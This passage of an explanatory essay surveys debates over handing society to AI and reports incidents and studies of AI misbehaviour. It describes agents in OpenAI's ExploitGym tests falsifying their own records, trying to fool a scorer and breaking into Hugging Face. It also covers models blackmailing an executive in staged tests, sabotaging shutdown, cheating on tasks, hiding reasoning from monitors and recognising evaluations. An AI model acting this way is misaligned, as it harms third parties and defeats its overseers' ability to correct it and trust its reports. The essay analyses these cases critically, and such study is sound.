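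Much of this is compatible, since Amodei denied holding the view himself, while Mills's sources attributed it to some of his employees. The dispute is about how to interpret his earlier remarks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that his post didn't address them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Amodei wants democratic processes to govern AI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for a project to build machines that replace people.

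Two of Amodei's rivals had spoken against handover before the report appeared, without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called it a "terrible idea", as Castro reports, and said people must remain in control as systems become more capable. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". But in the same post, quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, people can avoid a handover only by not building such a system.

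Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handover is a bad and unpopular solution but have nothing better. One of the more detailed alternatives comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who would use AI monitors to keep people in control and keep trustworthy systems ahead of dangerous ones. According to Mowshowitz, even this plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

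Dean Ball, another OpenAI executive, thinks the industry has accepted rule by AI too passively. He told an audience at Harvard that this "silent consensus" exists because people think rule by AI is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good, and he urged his listeners to reject it, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

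### Those who would welcome successors

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks that machines will succeed us and that we can be glad of it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority decides for humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He sees this as a great transition in the history of the universe, from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work, such as people and plants, to beings that minds can design. He suggests we could think of these new beings as our offspring and take pride in them.

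Sutton's last step is a more optimistic version of the second species argument. Both give reasons to expect an outcome but leave open whether it would be good. His comparison with children is appealing because most parents hope their children will outdo them, but children who do so don't usually displace their parents right away.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcast host, would entrust the future only to what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the path of life. He thinks it must be conscious and keep developing new kinds of value. He opposes a careless race to build superintelligence because it might produce something powerful that experiences nothing. Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland with no children" to describe a rich civilisation with nobody left to enjoy it.

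Faggella's condition makes his position more attractive but much harder to act on, because nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. Passing such a test also would not give a machine the right to rule, just as being wiser and happier than you does not entitle someone to your vote.

Others see humans mainly as a means of creating AI. The writer Ginevra Davis, whom Teslo quotes, says "man evolved to mine the silicon" and compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk has used the same comparison. Teslo thinks such views are uncommon, though she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

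### When a partner becomes a ward

A ward is a person whose guardian makes decisions for them. The guardian may be kind and decide well, so people could be treated well without still being partners. It is more useful to ask whether people can reverse a decision, understand it, and refuse it without consequences they couldn't bear.

Suppose a city office decides 400 disability claims a day. At first, AI summarises the files for the staff. Later it also drafts the decisions, and the staff sign them. The city doesn't replace staff who retire, and eventually one officer signs all 400, with about 70 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. By Amodei's distinction, the AI has at some point moved from completing a task to governing, but it would be hard to say on which day that happened.

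The city council can still vote to remove the system, but the people who knew how to assess claims have left. The council could test whether it could manage without the system by having staff handle a week's claims by hand every year, much as airlines make pilots practise flying without the autopilot. If the staff can't do it, the council can't in practice reverse the arrangement, even though it has the legal power to.

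Claimants don't all need to know how the system works, but somebody has to be able to tell them why the office refused a claim, and to notice when the reason is a bad one, without relying on the system's own account. Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws written by AI could become too complex for people to follow without AI's help. Castro quotes a broader fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Most people already need an accountant to understand the tax code, but accountants pay taxes too, so they have reason to complain if the rules become absurd.

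Refusing AI can become harder even though nobody forbids it. A claimant can realistically choose a human assessor if the wait is two weeks, but not if it is two years or the assessor just asks the AI system. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer, in practice, to deal with the courts. Countries face the same problem, since one that refuses military AI may be unable to defend itself.

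People can't easily refuse electricity either, but it doesn't govern them, because it doesn't decide anything. So the tests apply only where AI makes decisions. A driverless taxi passes all of them, at least while there are buses and human drivers. Alexander's godlike AI would fail the test of reversal unless it chose to let people overrule it. The state that depends on AI taxes is harder to classify. Its citizens can vote out the government and may understand its decisions, but they can't refuse them if the government pays their income and doesn't need their work.

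Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change as it happens, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised and how complex legislation becomes. The best early warning may be how hard it is to refuse to deal with AI. Refusing gets harder each time a human alternative closes for lack of customers, and the disability office could measure the difficulty now by recording how long people wait when they ask to see a person.

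## What AI agents have done unasked, and how it is read

A disability office can lose the power to overrule its software even if the software has no goals of its own. Whether any AI system already pursues such goals is a separate question, and in 2025 most of the evidence on it came from tests that researchers had staged.

### Staged tests and a social network for agents

In June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models, its own and its rivals', control of the email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and some rival models did so nearly as often. Critics objected that the experimenters had left the model almost no other way to avoid replacement. A model that has learned from thousands of novels may also have been continuing the story as a novel would.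 Blackmail would do a real executive much the same harm whichever explanation was right, but we can't infer from such a test how often models would threaten anyone in ordinary work.

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, had models solve maths problems and then warned them that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the model had two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to let itself be switched off. When they told the model that the shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. Palisade later found that some models still resisted under clearer instructions. A group at the UK's AI Security Institute compared this line of work to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions.

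Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, founded a religion and discussed how to talk without people reading along. For a few days this seemed more spontaneous, but the agents' human owners could tell them what to post, and the site couldn't reliably keep out people posing as agents. Some of the most striking posts may have been human jokes or advertisements.

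The events at OpenAI that July are harder to explain in these ways. OpenAI was running a test, but nobody staged the agents' actions or wrote their messages for them.

### The impossible tasks

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each name a flaw in a piece of software. An agent has to use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, meant each to work alone, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

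The most detailed outside account comes from two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace the trouble to tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym's developers had not intended any to be impossible, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be used, and they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. One agent worked for hours, concluded that its flaw could never produce the string, and left a note asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

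Figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) support this explanation. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had not been solved by any of the company's models. But those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents soon found a shortcut that gave them the hidden string for any task. They could have passed by handing it in, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the string. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got the string. Acting on this, they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never installed. Some looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records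 that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, all apparently small trials.

The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that somebody had left exposed online. The next day, after others showed they could get further in, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined. About 700 took part, including more than 90 per cent of those active on the board at the time. They reached internal systems and copied some private data.

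Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining, with more than one reason allowed per agent. In its classification, 97 sought information about the scorer, 89 sought a solution or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

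### Helping the group

As the first agent's computing allowance ran low, it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger allowance. The newcomer became the group's main organiser. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents it chose often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

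The agents also developed rules. One agent would "own" a shared piece of work, and others could ask for a pause or veto a plan. In one case an owner went silent, and a teammate wondered whether to do the owner's job. It looked up what agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages digitally. OpenAI also found agents that complained that others got in their way and ignored requests to stop.

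Some of the group's experiments would probably ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computation left, or that had already seen the shortcut answer and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Its recruiter replied that the result would save hundreds of others and asked it to honour its commitment, which it apparently did. Another still had a very large allowance and hesitated to waste it, but eventually wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

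This sacrifice was often small, because an agent that already expects to fail gives up little by helping. That doesn't explain why the agent helps at all, since it could also do nothing. Not every agent was willing to make the sacrifice. The agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment prepared to run it, but decided that the risk to its own task was too high and removed the experiment a few minutes before handing in its work.

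Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part, and another that kept using stolen login details but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI found others that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". While hundreds of other agents were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, one asked the group whether it could send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first obeyed.

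No agent warned a human, and a search of about 1,300 records found only three to six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one.

### What came from OpenAI and what came from the agents

Each agent had instructions to use one named flaw and nothing else, so the instructions don't support LeCun's claim that the agents in the incident did exactly what people had asked. But OpenAI did create many of the conditions that made the attack likely, some on purpose and some by accident.

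| What the agents did | What OpenAI had supplied |
|---|---|
| Tried for days to pass | The task, and training that rewarded persistence |
| Cheated | Instructions against it, but training that had sometimes rewarded it |
| Worked together | Training in teamwork for other settings, though it meant these agents to work alone |
| Chose organisers, made rules and shared out projects | No plan or instruction |
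| Attacked Hugging Face | No plan or instruction |
| Risked their own tasks for others | No instruction, though training in teamwork may have encouraged it |

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it had trained this model for abilities including persistence and collaboration among agents. The training also taught some unintended behaviour. For example, one agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the company's finding that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack.

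An earlier message board began on 12 May, during training, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking whether any other agent had it. More notes followed, and agents began to answer them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from exercises in which it had given agents an official tool for working together. The rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly level over one training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have had, rose sharply. In early July, while repairing the system that carried the board, OpenAI wiped it without knowing what it was. The agents that built a new board days later ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed.

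This looks like the process that produced the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the right because doing so had always earned a reward. Here, training had rewarded persistence, shortcuts and teamwork, and together they produced something nobody at OpenAI had intended. The group and its projects were therefore unplanned, but not spontaneous.

Whether this was independent agency depends on the agent. Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test that people had set, breaking the rules of the task but keeping its goal. The agents that helped others at the expense of their own chances are better candidates, because no developer or user had asked them to serve the group, and doing so did not help with their own tasks. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks, including one that remarked that it had "diverged" into work for the swarm. These agents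 therefore had a little independent agency for a few days. It was shallow, since they took up the group's aim from messages they had just read, and that aim was itself to pass the test.

### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove anything that was not public, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They state that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They add in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Not wanting to discourage future investigations affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction, they write, but they stand by their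 findings.

A more unusual problem is that there was too much evidence for people to read. There were about 1,300 agent records, and a single one often ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but admit they might have missed it. The counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable because the investigators could check them against the raw data. The accounts of what agents had in mind are less reliable, and some of the livelier anecdotes may make the group look better organised than it was.

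They could not question the research model. They also agreed with OpenAI to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. What we know about the training therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people understand the incident. Its account is unflattering, though. The company admits that one of its teams saw an agent using the board in late May, and that on 27 June its on-call staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

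### Warning shot or bad fence

Rao describes the two extremes of a dispute. Some people see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, with institutions, martyrs and an inherited culture, while others see an ordinary security failure, with badly isolated software and careless supervision.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is closer to the first pole. Writing for herself rather than METR, she judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test or peeking at an answer, while this one involved over a thousand agents working for days on ways to undermine the scoring and falsify their own records. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, which could grow into control of the company and its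 later models. She expected agents to be capable of setting up such a presence within about six months. Häggström, in *Going rogue*, also calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far.

Cotra's comparison is useful for judging abilities. Agents that can divide up a long project and continue it after some of them have stopped could do the same for a worse purpose. The comparison is less convincing as a measure of how close we are to a takeover, because a takeover needs a motive as well as skill. These agents were trying to get a better score. They often thought about how to get past automatic checks but very rarely about how to hide from people, and they didn't try to keep themselves running. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be stealthy, but she fears they easily could have been if they had thought that people, rather than a scoring program, stood in their way.

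Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as human and obscures more important issues. He doesn't think the events were trivial, and he describes two others. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to help each other with tasks, and imitated its administrator. In the other, during a UK AI Security Institute test of a model's hacking skills, an agent invented several people and used them to persuade a real programmer to accept harmful code. Moody's complaint is fair insofar as "rogue" implies a break from usual behaviour, since these agents were doing a slightly distorted version of what their training had rewarded. But calling the agents tools doesn't help much either, because ordinary tools don't ask each other for advice when a task is impossible.

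The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. He thinks reporters and politicians accepted a story that suits AI companies, which profit when people believe their products are immensely powerful. An expert interviewed by Live Science in July had also advised readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing. Higgins adds that METR's investigators did not examine the safeguards, so the public still can't tell how much of the blame belongs to the people who set up the test. Researchers who spoke to Scientific American agreed that the isolation and monitoring looked poor.

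OpenAI's findings partly support him. The company was not running its software for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

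But Higgins also writes that the agents coordinated because people had instructed them to, and both published investigations contradict him. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in other settings, but it meant these agents to work alone. Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they left or why they went to Hugging Face when they did. To explain that, we also need to consider the impossible tasks, the training and the messages from other agents.

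### Danger in numbers

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach (2026) and the researcher Harry Law argue that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned as a group. In their example, a hundred fishing boats set out and hear a warning that whales are near. Ninety turn back, but the ten that carry on return with full holds, so fewer boats will turn back next time. Well-behaved agents, they argue, may similarly lose out to others in a world that has no reputations, fines or police for agents.

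The July incident fits the second claim better than the first. No honest majority lost business to a few cheats, and nearly all the agents were copies of one model. If one copy finds a bad argument persuasive, the others probably will too. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson worries about this kind of failure, where many agents start behaving badly at almost the same time because they share a weakness. He also cautions that the board may have attracted badly behaved agents as much as it created them, since agents mostly found it while they were already looking for ways to cheat.

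Anderson also expects such groups to tend toward bigger ambitions. An agent can usually reach a modest goal alone, but one with an enormous goal gets stuck and looks for help. Within a group, agents whose goals need more influence will try harder to spread them. And if people keep shutting such groups down, the most persistent and secretive ones will be left. He admits that the July evidence is mixed. The agents did band together because they were stuck, and they rebuilt their board after losing the first one. But the group never aimed for more than passing the test, even though it organised hundreds of agents and broke into a company.

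A survey can't easily settle who is right about the agents' goals. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, giving ratings anonymously, reading one another's reasons and then revising. "Dangerous capabilities" ranked at or near the top for severity. On average, the experts gave it a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning something like a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. But that category covers harm from malicious people and from malfunction as well as from machines with the wrong goals, so an expert who thinks AI has no goals could give the same rating as one who fears a revolt. The experts also answered more than six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

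### What would show an end of the machines' own

Anderson distinguishes goals that depend on the situation from goals an agent keeps in every situation. The July agents clearly had the first kind. Most older worries about AI concern the second, because an agent that has the same goal in every job can wait for a good moment to pursue it. Several observations would help distinguish the two kinds of goal.

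Removing the reason for the behaviour would test whether the project was a means to an end or an end in itself. Suppose that on 10 July OpenAI had told the agents, in a way they trusted, that the scorer checked only the string and that they had all passed. Handing in their answers at that point would have shown that the project was a means to an end, whereas if they had gone on collecting login details and recruiting helpers, it would have become an end in itself, much as the agent in the keys-and-chests game went on collecting keys it could not use. Nobody told the agents this, so we don't know what they would have done. The experiment would be fairly cheap to run in a properly sealed system.

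Researchers could also give a thousand fresh copies of the research model a different job, such as ordinary bookkeeping that the copies could finish without help, and watch whether any looked for other agents or tried to gain access to more computers. The 47-fold difference between unsolved and solved tasks suggests that few would. One copy doing so would prove little, but the evidence would be much stronger if many copies, in unrelated jobs, kept working toward the same result.

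Agents rebuilt the message board within days of losing the first one, but this persistence after correction doesn't necessarily show determination. The agents that rebuilt it were new ones with the same kind of impossible task, and training had already taught their model that leaving notes for strangers could help. Those conditions could have produced the same behavior again without any agent caring about the board. Better evidence would be a model that kept finding new ways to contact other agents after developers had specifically retrained it not to, and when contact no longer helped with its tasks.

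What an agent gives up is also evidence of its aims. In other experiments, language models ranked outcomes consistently but would not write a better essay to bring about the ones they preferred. Some of the July agents gave up their own chance of success, which is stronger evidence of an aim than any stated preference. To learn whether they valued the group or had merely fallen into obeying it, researchers could offer them a choice between a peer's request and an easy success of their own, and vary how much the peer stood to gain. If an agent only obeys, the size of that gain should not affect its choice.

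All these tests become weaker as models get better at recognising them, since a model with a lasting aim would have reason to behave well while anyone was watching. One way around this is to observe agents at their ordinary work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, produced with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was a first attempt to judge the risk that agents inside those companies might set up operations outside the companies' control. It covered the four weeks up to 16 March. In May and June, OpenAI began the training runs that led to the July attack, so an assessment like this can be out of date within a few months.

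## Whether training can make machines care about people

OpenAI's agents learned during training to help one another, which nobody had asked for. Developers might also be able to train machines to care about people, but that concern would have to last as the machines grew more capable. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, thinks our survival depends on this. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any clever AI agent would soon develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*).

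### Mothers, guardrails and apprentices

Hinton also argues that the concern would last. He said most machines that cared about us "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct" because they wouldn't want us to die. Bostrom and Omohundro had argued that a capable machine would protect whatever final goals it had, and Hinton applies the same reasoning to a good goal. But a machine whose concern for us was slightly wrong would also protect the mistake.

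The comparison with mothers has other weaknesses. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, so people in its position would be wards, not partners. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives. And mothers usually favour their own children, so a machine that mothered one company's customers might do little for anyone else.

Hinton proposes a goal but doesn't specify a method. Developers would need a way to score concern for people during training, and the score would have to distinguish caring about someone from pleasing them. User ratings don't do this well, because people often rate flattering answers highly.

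LeCun replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he wants to build systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans. He would also include many simple rules, such as "Don't run people over". LeCun thinks these would do for machines what instincts do for animals. He adds that, as a useful side effect, parental instincts lead people and many other animals to protect helpless creatures of other species, even some they might otherwise eat.

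His design needs a machine that predicts the results of its actions. The mathematician David Mumford describes an early version in *AIs and Humans with Agency* (Mumford, 2026). One part of the system reduces each image of a scene to a few important numbers, and another predicts how an action will change them. Given a starting scene and a desired one, the system searches for the actions that lead from one to the other at the lowest cost. A guardrail could be an extra cost:

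total cost = cost of the task + cost of breaking guardrails

Suppose a kitchen robot carrying a knife can reach the sink in five seconds by passing close to a child, or in nine by going round. If each second adds 1 penalty point and passing close to anyone adds 100, the routes total 105 and 9, so the robot goes round. The developer wrote this rule, and the robot applies it to every plan. Developers can't write rules into a trained language model this way.

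Nobody knows how to measure empathy the way the robot can measure its distance from a child. The system would have to predict what people feel and want, and decide how much each person's wishes should count. To be subservient, it would also have to determine whom to obey when people disagree. If it learned these things from examples, it could learn them wrongly, much as the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal. Mumford's example covers only simple robot movements, and he says it is unclear whether the approach would work in social situations.

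Mumford worries that agents will gain power without learning to nurture. He argues that all natural life has drives both to control its environment and to protect and nurture its offspring, while AI agents have the power but "no understanding of nurturing, let alone of love". "All natural life" is an exaggeration, since cod lay millions of eggs and leave them, but his point applies to animals that live in close groups, which are the ones we would want an AI colleague to resemble.

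Children begin to understand that other people have minds of their own at about four or five, and they learn to plan like adults only in adolescence. Mumford thinks an AI agent would similarly have to start as an apprentice, getting to know its co-workers and remembering its mistakes. He imagines one language model connected to many agents, each with a planning part that works like the front of the human brain. The biggest obstacle may be a lack of training data. A system can learn a game by playing against itself, and a robot might learn to move from videos of workers, but social life is subtler. He writes that the novel is the nearest thing to a simulation of social life, but he isn't sure that developers could use novels for this.

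### How bad conduct spreads

Concern for people would be of little use if a model showed it only in situations like those in its training. Some of the best evidence that trained behaviour can spread to other situations comes from training that made models worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

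Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws in order to teach a security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers. The spread of misalignment therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about its author. A model that learns to harm users secretly may become more like a character who would do so, which fits Anthropic's idea that training selects one of the many characters a network can play.

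Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of bad training. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models, including a very small one, on bad medical advice. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred examples of good conduct could largely reverse it. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on real programming exercises used in training. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour, although the model still cheated.

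These results help explain how a developer could accidentally damage a model's character just by rewarding a shortcut. They also offer some hope, because good conduct might spread in the same way.

### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this using Anthropic's staged blackmail test and two others, in which an AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average. The Anthropic researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of examples, measuring the size of each set in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

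| Training examples | Approximate size | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in a similar situation behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The small improvement in the second row is surprising, because every example showed an AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test. The advice examples were much less like the test, since the person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much material about AIs in trouble.

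The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misconduct, whereas training on cases like the test brought no such improvement. Anthropic had used such cases to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included the broader methods.

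The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

Fiction helped too, which partly answers Mumford's doubt about novels. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories in one set of about 12,000 described how a character stayed calm or set boundaries in ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. A model that has learned from stories not to blackmail an executive may still be bad at judging what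 its colleagues want.

These tests measure restraint more than care. An AI passes if it doesn't blackmail anyone, even if it makes no effort to help. For the examples in the third row, the most effective instruction was to be transparent, follow the rules and leave final decisions to humans. That is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to the maternal instincts Hinton proposes. Claude Fable 5.1's generosity to other AIs in Perrault and Wilder's experiments looks more like care.

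What training teaches may also apply to the Claude character more than to the whole network. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what "you" believe than when asked what Claude believes, and Kutasov and colleagues found this difference even in Opus 4.5.

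Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement survived further training, but that training used exercises meant to make the model harmless. Training that rewards finishing a task by any means would be a harder test. They say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that encourage cheating.

Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), was less hopeful in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice experiment, where one kind of training carried over well and another didn't. But the experiment shows what careful training can do, while Lindsey's remark is a better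 guide to what developers should usually expect.

### How much current models differ

Developers have had more success with some models than with others. The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with a score or crossing a boundary they should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average cheating rate over 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the full range.

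| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. The estimates are too rough for the exact order of the best models to mean much, since the range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. The most capable models in the table are among those that cheat least, and the newer Claude Opus cheats less than the older one. So cheating isn't an unavoidable result of greater ability, at least so far.

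A low rate on ordinary tasks might not hold on other tasks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The tests differed from Gray Swan's and mostly used earlier models, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

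Other agents can also undo good behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent copied a teammate's cheat after seeing it succeed. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that it had been rejected. The habit also carried over to new problems where agents had no teammates' work to look at. There, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

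A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs might therefore behave much worse in a group. If each of 100 agents independently had that chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. The others might then see what it had done. We can't tell from Gray Swan's figure whether GPT-6.2 Astra would copy a cheat as readily as the models Vaid tested.

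### Models that recognise a test

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, but these findings make its good scores hard to interpret.

Let *m* be how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and let *a* be the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, its measured rate of misconduct is

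(1 − *a*)*m*

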